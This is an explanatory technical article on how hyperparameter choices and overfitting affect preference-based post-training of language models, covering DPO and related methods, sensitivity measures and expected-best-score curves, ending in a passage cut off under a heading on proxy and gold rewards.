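# Hyperparameter Sensitivity and Overfitting in Preference-Based Post-Training of Language Models

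## How preference-based post-training works and which settings it has

Preference-based post-training adjusts an already capable language model towards the responses that people, or an AI system standing in for them, prefer. It follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) over a very large body of text. The older approach is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, introduced a simpler one, DPO.

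All of these methods have hyperparameters, which are settings that a person fixes before a run starts, such as the size of each update or the number of passes over the data. A bad choice can leave the model almost unchanged, or change it so much that it overfits, meaning that it fits accidents of its training data and does worse on new prompts. Good choices are not obvious in advance. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that DPO appeared in May 2023 and that people needed until about the autumn to find data and settings that made it work.

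### Preference pairs and the reward model

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good responses and train the model to give those responses higher probability. The loss, the quantity that training lowers, is −log π(y|x), where π is the model, x the prompt and y the response. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a long response has a large negative log-probability even when each token is fairly likely.

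The SFT loss has no term that lowers the probability of bad responses. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model on only the better responses of a dialogue dataset, and the log-probability of the worse responses rose as well. Preference pairs let training contrast better responses with worse ones. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, the one a labeller preferred (the chosen response, $y_c$) and the other (the rejected response, $y_r$).

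To turn such choices into numbers, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward r, and the probability that a labeller prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

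In classic RLHF, developers then train a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Its loss on a pair is −log σ(r(x, $y_c$) − r(x, $y_r$)), which falls as the chosen response scores further above the rejected one. With the reward model in place, they train the language model itself on this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

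Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, the frozen model from which preference training starts, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$) over responses that the trained model generates, and it measures how far the trained model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

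### From the objective to the DPO loss

DPO removes the separate reward model by solving this objective on paper. Write the KL divergence as an average of log-ratios and divide everything by −β. Maximising the objective is then the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator summed to one over all responses. Dividing the denominator by its sum, Z(x), makes it do so, and because Z(x) does not depend on π, the best π stays the same. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best model is

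$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the response's reward. A smaller β makes this reweighting stronger. If one response has a reward 1 higher than another, its relative odds rise by a factor of about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Nobody can compute Z(x), which runs over every possible response, but there is a way round it. Solving the last equation for the reward gives

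$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of π*, apply the reward model's loss, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

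The margin m is how much more the trained model has raised the chosen response's log-probability than the rejected one's, relative to the reference model. The derivation applies to an exact optimum over all responses, but a real run uses a finite set of pairs, on which β may fail to keep the model close to the reference model.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110. At the first step the trained model is identical to the reference, so m = 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, for every pair. Some steps later, the trained model gives −115 and −118. The chosen response's log-probability has risen by 5 and the rejected one's has fallen by 8, so m = 13. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(1.3) = 0.241.

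Suppose training had instead led to −124 and −127. The chosen response is now less likely than it was at the start, but m is again 13 and the loss is again 0.241, because the loss depends only on the margin. Lambert uses a DPO run on Olmo 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, to show that the margin can widen while the log-probability of the chosen response drifts down.

β also changes how hard a pair pulls on the model. The gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and strength of the update, contains the factor β·σ(−βm). For the pair above, that factor is 0.021 at β = 0.1, 0.005 at β = 0.01 and below 0.001 at β = 0.5, where the loss already counts the pair as nearly settled. So changing β alters the speed of learning as well as the intended distance from the reference model, and a learning rate that suits one β need not suit another.

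### IPO, SimPO and ORPO

DPO is one of many direct alignment methods, which train the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which comes from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared distance between the margin and a fixed target:

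$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit, though more and more slowly. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the resulting risk that DPO regularises too little and ends in a model that always gives the same answer. IPO instead sets a target for the margin and penalises overshooting it as much as falling short. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so the pair with m = 13 has a loss of 64 and training lowers its margin. At τ = 0.01 the target is 50, so training raises the same pair's margin. The target is relative to the reference model from which training started. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows, by rearranging the loss, that a pair the reference model ranks badly enough therefore stays in the wrong order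 even at zero loss.

SimPO, from *SimPO* (2024) by Meng, Xia and Chen, drops the reference model, divides each log-probability by the response's length |y| in tokens, and requires the chosen response to lead by a target γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

If the chosen response in the example has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 80, their average log-probabilities per token are −1.15 and −1.475, a difference of 0.325. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the term in brackets is 0.65 − 1 = −0.35 and the SimPO loss is 0.883. The scaled difference of 0.65 is below SimPO's target margin of 1, although the pair already has a positive margin under DPO at β = 0.1.

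ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) folds the preference term into SFT, so that one training stage does both jobs without a reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_r\mid x)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}_\theta = \frac{P_\theta}{1-P_\theta}$$

$P_\theta$ is the length-normalised probability, the exponential of the average log-probability per token. On the same pair, the SFT part is 1.15 and the preference part is 0.495. At λ = 0.1, which Hong and colleagues used for Mistral 7B, the preference part adds only about 0.05, so the run is mostly SFT with a small penalty on the rejected response.

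### PPO and GRPO

Direct alignment methods are usually offline, meaning that the pairs exist before training starts. Reinforcement learning is online, since the model generates new responses during training, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the standard algorithm. It usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. It also trains a value model to predict the expected reward and compares each response's reward with that prediction. PPO clips its updates, so once a token's probability has changed by more than a fraction ε since the model generated the response, changing it further in the same direction does not improve the training objective.

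Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the value model. It generates a group of G responses to the same prompt and standardises each reward within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If one response in a group of four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, that response gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, as a result, GRPO runs often use far more responses per prompt than PPO runs, and the standard implementation puts the KL term in the loss instead of the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes the GRPO objective with a KL coefficient that may be zero, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the KL term altogether.

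Developers still use DPO alongside these methods. Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, among the open models trained with it, though he regards it as a way to get a solid model, not the best one.

### The settings and their usual values

The learning rate scales every update. It normally follows a schedule, rising from zero during a short warm-up and, in many runs, then decaying along a cosine curve. The batch size is the number of pairs used for one update, and an epoch is one pass through the dataset. The number of updates in a run depends on the dataset size, the batch size and the number of epochs. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with AI-labelled preferences, has about 61,000 pairs in the version that Hong and colleagues used, so one epoch at batch size 128 takes fewer than 480 updates.

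| Method and source | Method-specific terms | Learning rate | Batch size and epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Rafailov and colleagues | β = 0.1 (0.5 for summarisation) | 1×10⁻⁶ | 64 |
| DPO, Meng and colleagues | β from 0.01 to 0.1 | 3×10⁻⁷ to 1×10⁻⁶ | 128, one epoch |
| IPO, Meng and colleagues | τ from 0.01 to 1 | 3×10⁻⁷ to 1×10⁻⁶ | 128, one epoch |
| SimPO, Meng and colleagues | β from 2 to 2.5, γ from 0.3 to 1.6 | 3×10⁻⁷ to 1×10⁻⁶ | 128, one epoch |
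| ORPO, Hong and colleagues | λ from 0.1 to 0.25 | 8×10⁻⁶ | up to 10 epochs |
| PPO, Hong and colleagues | initial KL coefficient 0.1 | 1×10⁻⁵ | 64, four passes per batch |

ORPO's learning rate is roughly ten times DPO's, which makes sense because ORPO also has to teach a base model to follow instructions. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) searched learning rates from 6×10⁻⁶ to 1×10⁻⁵ when running ORPO on a base model, and from 5×10⁻⁷ to 1×10⁻⁶ when starting from an SFT model.

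In the β column, DPO's 0.1 and SimPO's 2 are on different scales. DPO multiplies β by a difference between sums over whole responses, 13 in the example, whereas SimPO multiplies it by a difference between per-token averages, 0.325. Setting DPO's β to 2 would give βm = 26, a loss of about 5×10⁻¹² and practically no further learning from that pair. SimPO's larger β also doesn't keep the model closer to a reference model, because SimPO doesn't use one. Meng and colleagues attribute the small drift they measured partly to a small learning rate and varied data.

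The notation is also inconsistent. Lambert writes IPO's τ as β, and Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that some codebases use "beta" for the loss weight written as λ in ORPO's formula.

The choice of dataset is also a setting, and it includes who wrote the responses. In one set-up, Meng and colleagues kept only the prompts from UltraFeedback and had the model being trained write five responses to each. They scored the responses with a small ranking model, then used the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.

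Finally, a practitioner decides which weights to train. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and adds a correction BA to selected weight matrices, training only the two thin matrices B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this reduces the number of trainable parameters from 16.8 million to about 131,000. LoRA saves memory, and switching off the correction recovers the reference model without storing a second copy. It also requires choosing the rank, a scaling factor, which matrices to adapt, and a learning rate, which usually has to be higher than in full fine-tuning.

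### Two common benchmarks

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions. Its score is a win rate, the share of questions on which GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, picks the tested model's response over one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Because the judge favors long answers, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to remove the effect of length. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this change raised the score's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models, from 0.93 to 0.98.

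Arena-Hard has 500 demanding, mostly technical prompts selected from crowdsourced queries, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each response against one from an older GPT-4. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings at a cost of about $20 per evaluation. That agreement was measured across many different models, so it doesn't establish how much a gap of a point or two between similar models means.

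## What hyperparameter sensitivity is and how it is measured

Hyperparameter sensitivity is how much a method's result changes when its configuration changes, where a configuration is one complete choice of settings for a training run. Measuring it requires a fixed set of configurations H, a model, a dataset and a score. If S(h) is the score that the method reaches with configuration h, sensitivity is a property of the whole collection of scores S(h) over H. Strictly speaking, the sensitivity of DPO is therefore defined only for a given set of learning rates and β values, on a given model and benchmark.

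The effect can be large. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on models from the open Qwen3 family over a grid of learning rates and β. At four billion parameters, the best and worst configurations were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the better model wins about 84.5% of direct comparisons. That gap is larger than DPO's 176-point gain over the SFT model, and the worst configurations scored below the SFT model.

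*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found less sensitivity, describing the choice of learning rate as "not highly sensitive". The two findings are compatible because the setups differ. This study's task was paraphrase detection, with the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one, and DPO started from a model already trained with nine epochs of SFT. Such a model plausibly has fewer ways to fail than one that writes whole answers. The search was also narrower, varying the learning rate at β = 0.2 and then β at the best learning rate. Varying one setting at a time can miss the effects of combinations, and β and the learning rate do interact.

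### Seeds, divergence and wrong labels

Two runs with the same configuration but different seeds (the numbers that fix random choices such as data order) give different scores. This variation is separate from hyperparameter sensitivity, but it limits how small a difference between configurations one can detect. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports both for DPO runs on Ministral 8B. Accuracy on a legal test set was 70.1 at β = 0.01, 71.8 at 0.05, 73.7 at 0.1 and 72.9 at 0.2. Three seeds at the default settings, on a slightly enlarged training set, gave 72.0 ± 0.6. If 0.6 is a standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.85. The 0.8-point gap between β = 0.1 and β = 0.2 could therefore easily be seed variation, while the 3.6-point gap between 0.1 and 0.01 probably isn't.

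Confidence intervals don't always include variation between training runs. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports all twelve configurations of a sweep over two versions of its method, three learning rates and two training lengths. Its stated purpose is to show sensitivity, not to choose the best configuration. Eleven of the twelve had a positive estimated reward difference. The intervals come from resampling the 224 test prompts, so they measure how much the results for the trained models depend on the choice of prompts. The paper leaves broader replication across training seeds to future work.

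A run diverges when its loss or weights grow out of control. In the legal sweep, a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ already caused spikes in the size of the gradient. How the analyst handles diverged runs affects the measured sensitivity. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, excluded settings that diverged in more than 10% of their runs and averaged the remaining settings over the runs that survived. This keeps a few extreme values from distorting the average, but a method that fails on a fifth of its grid and scores evenly on the rest would then look easy to tune. The share of failed runs should therefore be reported separately.

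Robustness to wrong labels is a different property from hyperparameter sensitivity, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other. To measure robustness, one corrupts a growing share of the preference pairs and keeps the configuration fixed, whereas measuring sensitivity means varying the configuration on fixed data. *PLC-DPO* (2026) presents a method for noisy and ambiguous preferences that has at least six hyperparameters of its own, and tests six of them at four values each. Across these 24 configurations, the win rate against a DPO model ranged from 52.9% to 64.4%. All of them beat DPO, but the sweep changes only one setting at a time and doesn't include the learning rate.

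### Measures over one set of configurations

Two hypothetical methods show why the choice of measure matters. Method A scores 30 in 10% of its configurations and 20 in the rest, while Method B scores 26 in all of its configurations.

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 30 | 26 |
| Mean over configurations | 21 | 26 |
| 75th percentile | 20 | 26 |
| Share of configurations within 2 points of the method's own best | 10% | 100% |

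A has the higher best score, but B does better on every other measure. The best score is what someone would get from an exhaustive search, and the mean is what they would get on average by picking one configuration at random. Neither quite matches how people choose hyperparameters. The 75th percentile, the score that the top quarter of configurations reach or exceed, roughly approximates the result of a modest search.

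The same calculation works on real runs, using the published scores for 24 configurations of PLC-DPO. The best score is 64.4, the mean is 59.3, and the median is about 60.2. Six of the 24 configurations are within three points of the best. The default configuration scores 58.3, below 16 of the 24, so the reported gain over DPO doesn't depend on an unusually lucky default.

The share of configurations near the best is one measure of how wide the near-best region is, but for a single setting, a range is more useful. In the legal sweep, accuracy stays within one point of the best from β = 0.1 to β = 0.2, a factor of two. The region may extend further, because 0.2 was the highest value in the sweep. On Mahadik and colleagues' main dataset, the configuration with the best average over eleven benchmarks used β = 0.01, the lowest value they tried, at every model size. When the best value is at the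 edge of a grid, the grid can't show how wide the good region is or where its centre lies.

### Carrying a setting to another model or task

A method with a narrow good region is still convenient if the region stays in the same place, since one person can find it and publish it. This makes it worth measuring what a configuration loses when it moves. Mahadik and colleagues use normalised regret. For a configuration h carried to a new target, with S now the score on that target,

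$$\mathrm{Regret}(h) = \frac{\max_{j \in H} S(j) - S(h)}{\max_{j \in H} S(j) - \min_{j \in H} S(j)}$$

Regret is 0 if h, the best configuration on one dataset, is also the best on the target dataset, and 1 if it is the worst there. When the best of nine shared configurations on one preference dataset was used on another, UltraFeedback, regret was 0 for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.67 at 4 billion, and 1.00 at both 8 billion and 14 billion, where the chosen configuration was the worst of the nine.

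Because regret is relative to the grid, the worst of nine configurations has a regret of 1 even if they all score between 50.0 and 50.2. Regret should therefore be interpreted alongside the raw spread. With one seed per configuration, as here, noise can also determine which configuration ranks worst when the spread is small.

Adkins and colleagues build their definition of sensitivity on the same concern. They work on classic reinforcement learning, where an algorithm has to perform in several environments, such as simulated robots with different bodies. Write Γ(e, h) for the score of setting h in environment e, rescaled so that environments are comparable: the 5th percentile of all observed scores becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. With |E| environments, the sensitivity is

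$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e} \max_{h} \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_{h} \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e} \Gamma(e,h)$$

The left-hand term is the average score when each environment gets its own best setting. The right-hand term is the average score of the best single setting used everywhere. Suppose one setting scores 1.0 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second, and another scores 0.4 and 0.9. Tuning each environment separately gives an average of 0.95 and the best single setting gives 0.65, so Φ = 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30.

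This differs from the measures in the table. If the same 10% of method A's configurations are good on every task, then Φ = 0, even though the other 90% are poor. A would count as sensitive for a user who has to search for a setting, but not for one who can copy a setting from someone else. For preference training, an "environment" would be a combination of starting model, preference dataset and benchmark. The regrets above suggest that the best configuration can vary a good deal between such combinations.

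Adkins and colleagues applied the definition to PPO and six variants that normalise some quantity during training, which is often recommended for making tuning easier. They tested 625 settings of each algorithm in five environments with 200 runs each, over 4.3 million runs in total. No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity, Φ. All three ways of normalising the advantage (an estimate of how much better an action was than expected) raised both, and two of them raised Φ by more than the tuned score. Since the score of the best fixed setting equals the tuned score minus Φ, these two variants did worse than plain PPO when one setting was used for all environments, even though they would look like improvements if only tuned scores were compared.

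They also count how many hyperparameters a user must tune separately in each environment to keep 95% of the fully tuned score. Two algorithms with the same Φ can differ on this count, because one may need a single hyperparameter tuned and the other all four. They point out that both measures depend on the environments and the spacing of the grid, and that adding easy environments in which every setting does well could make an algorithm look less sensitive. Their evidence comes from small networks controlling simulated bodies, so their findings are less likely than their definition to carry over to language models.

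### The expected best score after k trials

Practitioners most directly need to know the best score they can expect after trying k configurations. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting this expected maximum as a curve over k. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) had already worked it out for comparing network architectures.

The derivation is short. Draw k configurations at random and independently. The best of them scores at most v only if all k of them do, so

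$$P(\text{best of } k \le v) = P(S \le v)^k$$

For method A, the chance that all k configurations score 20 is 0.9^k, so the expected best score is 20 + 10(1 − 0.9^k). That is 21.0 after one trial, 24.1 after five, 25.7 after eight, 26.1 after nine and 28.8 after 20. Method B scores 26 from the first trial, so A overtakes it only at k = 9. The better method therefore depends on the tuning budget, and reporting 30 against 26 assumes a large budget.

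Dodge and colleagues found such crossings in real comparisons. On a sentiment task, logistic regression had higher expected accuracy than a convolutional neural network for budgets of up to about ten trials, but lower for larger budgets. They also compared three ways of representing words, measuring the budget in time instead of trials. The simplest did best below two hours, a second did best between about six hours and a day, and the most compute-intensive did best at around ten days.

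In practice one has N finished trials and has to estimate the curve from them. With the scores sorted from lowest, v₁, to highest, v_N, the estimate is

$$\hat{E}_k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^k - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^k\right]$$

*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) uses the same quantity to compare optimisers and rederives its formula because the original contained inaccuracies. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) raised the more serious objection that the estimate is too low on average. It amounts to drawing k trials from the N with replacement, so it sometimes draws the same trial twice and misses the best one. They proposed averaging over subsets of k different trials, which removes the bias. They also found that the usual 95% bootstrap confidence intervals contained the true value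 only about 70% of the time by k = 20.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that an unbiased estimate can still be worse than a biased one. Suppose a researcher runs ten trials of Method A to estimate its expected best-of-ten score, which is 26.5. The unbiased estimate is the highest score observed, so it is 20 if no trial hit a good configuration (a 35% chance) and 30 otherwise. The original estimate is too low on average, at 24.9, but it varies less, so its typical error (root mean square) is 4.1 points, against 4.8 for the unbiased estimate. When they resampled 100 real trials for each of two text classifiers, the unbiased estimate also led to the wrong choice of classifier more often. They therefore still recommend the original estimate.

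An error of four points is large on a curve that runs from 20 to 30, so the curve should be shown with its uncertainty. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, drew two samples of 25 trials from the same search data and got opposite answers about whether one classifier ever beats another. They construct bands that contain the entire curve with a chosen probability, for any distribution of scores. The method puts upper and lower bounds on P(S ≤ v), the probability that one trial scores at most v, and raises them to the power k, the number of trials. With 48 trials per model, their bands for two versions of the language model DeBERTa didn't overlap, which is strong evidence that the newer one is better at every budget they covered.

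Lourie and colleagues prefer the median of the best score to its mean. For method A, the median jumps from 20 to 30 at k = 7, when the chance of having found a good configuration first exceeds one half, so A overtakes B two trials earlier than on the mean curve. They also use the curves to measure tuning risk, the loss from leaving one setting at its default while tuning the others. This comparison depends on how much of the budget each trial uses. In their example, trials that tuned the number of epochs used a different amount from trials at the default of three. After adjusting for this, they found weak evidence that leaving it at three was the better use of the budget.

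Curves like these are hard to obtain for preference training because they assume random search, while most studies use grids, and because they need dozens of runs per method. Mahadik and colleagues tried between 10 and 18 configurations per model size on their main dataset, and their DPO runs took about 8,450 hours on H100 GPUs. One can compute the expected best score among k configurations picked at random from a finished grid, but the result describes only that grid.

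### DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO over whole grids

*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to compare direct alignment methods in this way. It criticizes the practice of comparing a new method's best configuration with a baseline at default settings, and examines which method is most likely to do well when hyperparameter search is limited.

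They compared DPO, SimPO and a variant of their own, LN-DPO (length-normalised DPO), which divides each log-ratio in the DPO loss by the length of its response in tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LN\text{-}DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

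In the pair from the previous section, the chosen response has 100 tokens and has gained 5 in log-probability, while the rejected response has 80 tokens and has lost 8. The difference per token is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, so with β = 2 the LN-DPO loss is −log σ(0.30) = 0.554. Rearranging the terms shows that LN-DPO is SimPO with a different target margin for each pair. The target margin is β times the chosen response's lead in average log-probability per token under the reference model, and for this pair it is 0.35.

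LN-DPO thus targets a larger lead on pairs that the reference model already separates and a smaller one on close pairs. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that this could make LN-DPO less prone to overfitting and less sensitive to wrong labels, but they didn't test the claim about labels by corrupting any. Meng and colleagues added a similar method to their SimPO experiments at about the same time.

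All runs started from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version of Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. Training used a filtered part of SafeRLHF, a preference dataset about safety and helpfulness, and testing used prompts from HH-RLHF, which has similar aims but different origins. The grids were as follows.

| Method | Method-specific values | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | β = 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 5 |
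| LN-DPO | β = 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 | 6 |
| SimPO | β = 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5; γ = 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 24 |

Ahrabian and colleagues trained each combination for one or three epochs at each learning rate in a shared list, with a batch size of 256. The experiments took roughly 86,000 GPU-hours. They scored responses of up to 256 tokens with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, using its score as the gold reward, which stands in for true preference.

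The methods' mean scores were nearly equal at their best configurations. DPO scored 1.6, while LN-DPO scored 0.3% higher and SimPO 2.7% higher, a gap of less than 0.05 points. Response length and KL divergence from the SFT model differed more. DPO's responses averaged about 120 tokens, while LN-DPO's were 16% shorter and SimPO's 23% shorter. Compared with DPO, KL divergence was 26% lower for LN-DPO and 21% lower for SimPO, although SimPO's loss contains no reference model.

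Ahrabian and colleagues report that performance dropped sharply from DPO's best model to its 75th-percentile model, but not for SimPO or LN-DPO. DPO's best model beat SimPO's best on 47.5% of prompts, and its 75th-percentile model beat SimPO's on 44.3%. SimPO and LN-DPO also had higher average scores across the whole hyperparameter grids, and many DPO runs failed to learn anything beyond the SFT model. The paper recommends starting with SimPO, with β between 1.0 and 1.5 and γ around 1.2.

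Some of this difference may come from the grids rather than the methods. DPO's values of β span a factor of 50, LN-DPO's a factor of 3.5 and SimPO's a factor of 2.5, while SimPO's γ varies by a factor of about 3. SimPO's grid also lies close to values that Meng and colleagues had already found to work, while two of DPO's five values, 0.3 and 0.5, lie above the range they searched for DPO. Ahrabian and colleagues found that DPO scored higher with lower β. Pairs settle early at high β, which probably explains some of the runs that barely moved. The runs with β at 0.3 or 0.5 make up 40% of DPO's total, and removing them would very likely raise its mean and percentiles.

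This effect can be strong. If we remove two thirds of Method A's grid, all of it poor configurations, 30% of the remaining configurations score 30. A then overtakes B at k = 3 instead of k = 9, even though the method itself is unchanged.

Ahrabian and colleagues say they extended each range in their grids until the scores levelled off or became extremely variable. The wide range for DPO is also realistic, since Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5 for summarisation and a newcomer might well copy it. So the finding holds for a user who searches these ranges without prior knowledge, but it doesn't establish that DPO is more sensitive than SimPO for someone who starts from β between 0.01 and 0.1. SimPO's best score also comes from almost five times as many runs as DPO's, which gave it more chances at a lucky result, and the gap between the two best scores is small enough for that to matter.

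The near-equality of the three methods at their best is also uncertain because one reward model produced the mean scores and every win rate, so an error in that model would affect them all. Ahrabian and colleagues acknowledge that better reward models had appeared by the time they finished, but say they kept the older, smaller one because of the number of runs. They also chose the SFT starting point by its performance on the test set. A stricter gold reward might separate the three methods at their best or change which configurations count as good, but the study can't show which with one starting model and one pair of datasets.

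## Overfitting the preference data and over-optimising the reward

People use "overfitting" for three different failures in preference training. A model can memorise its training pairs, including wrong labels, and do worse on new pairs. It can over-optimise a proxy reward, where training keeps raising a learned score while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. A researcher can also pick settings that happen to suit one benchmark. In that case, the training run may have gone well, and the mistake is in how the researcher chose which run to report.

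All three are cases of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes ordinary overfitting as a case where the measure is the score on a finite sample and the real aim is performance on data outside that sample.

| Failure | What keeps improving | What gets worse |
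|---|---|---|
| Memorising the pairs | Loss on the training pairs | Loss on held-out pairs from the same source |
| Over-optimising a proxy reward | Proxy reward, or the margin in DPO | Gold reward or win rate of newly generated responses |
| Choosing settings for one benchmark | Best score on that benchmark | Score of the same model on other prompts |

Held-out pairs are the natural check for memorisation, but they can miss over-optimisation completely because it appears in the trained model's new responses, and the pairs contain only responses that another model or a person wrote earlier. Problems with benchmark selection come mostly from noise and the number of configurations tried, so they belong under evaluation.

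### Memorising the preference pairs

Preference labels are noisy even when annotators are careful. When two rewards differ by 1, for example, the Bradley–Terry model implies that 27% of the labels favour the worse response. The lowest average loss a model can achieve on fresh labels for these pairs is 0.58, which it reaches by predicting exactly that share.

Now suppose training has pushed βm to 5 in favour of the labelled winner in every training pair. The training loss is then 0.007, far below 0.58, only because the model has also fitted the labels that favour the worse response by chance. If it is equally confident on new pairs of this kind and always favours the better response, its loss on them is about 1.35, almost twice the 0.693 at the start of training. Its accuracy on the new pairs is still 73%, the highest possible. So held-out loss can reveal this overconfidence when held-out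 accuracy doesn't.

In a small test, Gao and colleagues examined whether reward models trained on few comparisons did badly because they had taken too few update steps. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a held-out loss of 0.686, barely better than chance. Four passes over the same data gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Repetition also made no difference to the gold reward after optimisation. The extra passes were nearly useless, but they did no visible harm. However, four passes over a small dataset is a mild test, and it concerns reward models, so it is weak evidence of how many pairs a language model memorises in a long DPO run.

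Most DPO runs make only one pass over the preference data. Each pair is new to the model during that pass, so the loss on a batch just before its update is effectively a held-out loss. In many runs, the model's responses get worse within this first epoch. Repeated exposure to the same pairs can't be the cause, and over-optimisation is the better explanation.

### Proxy rewards and gold rewards

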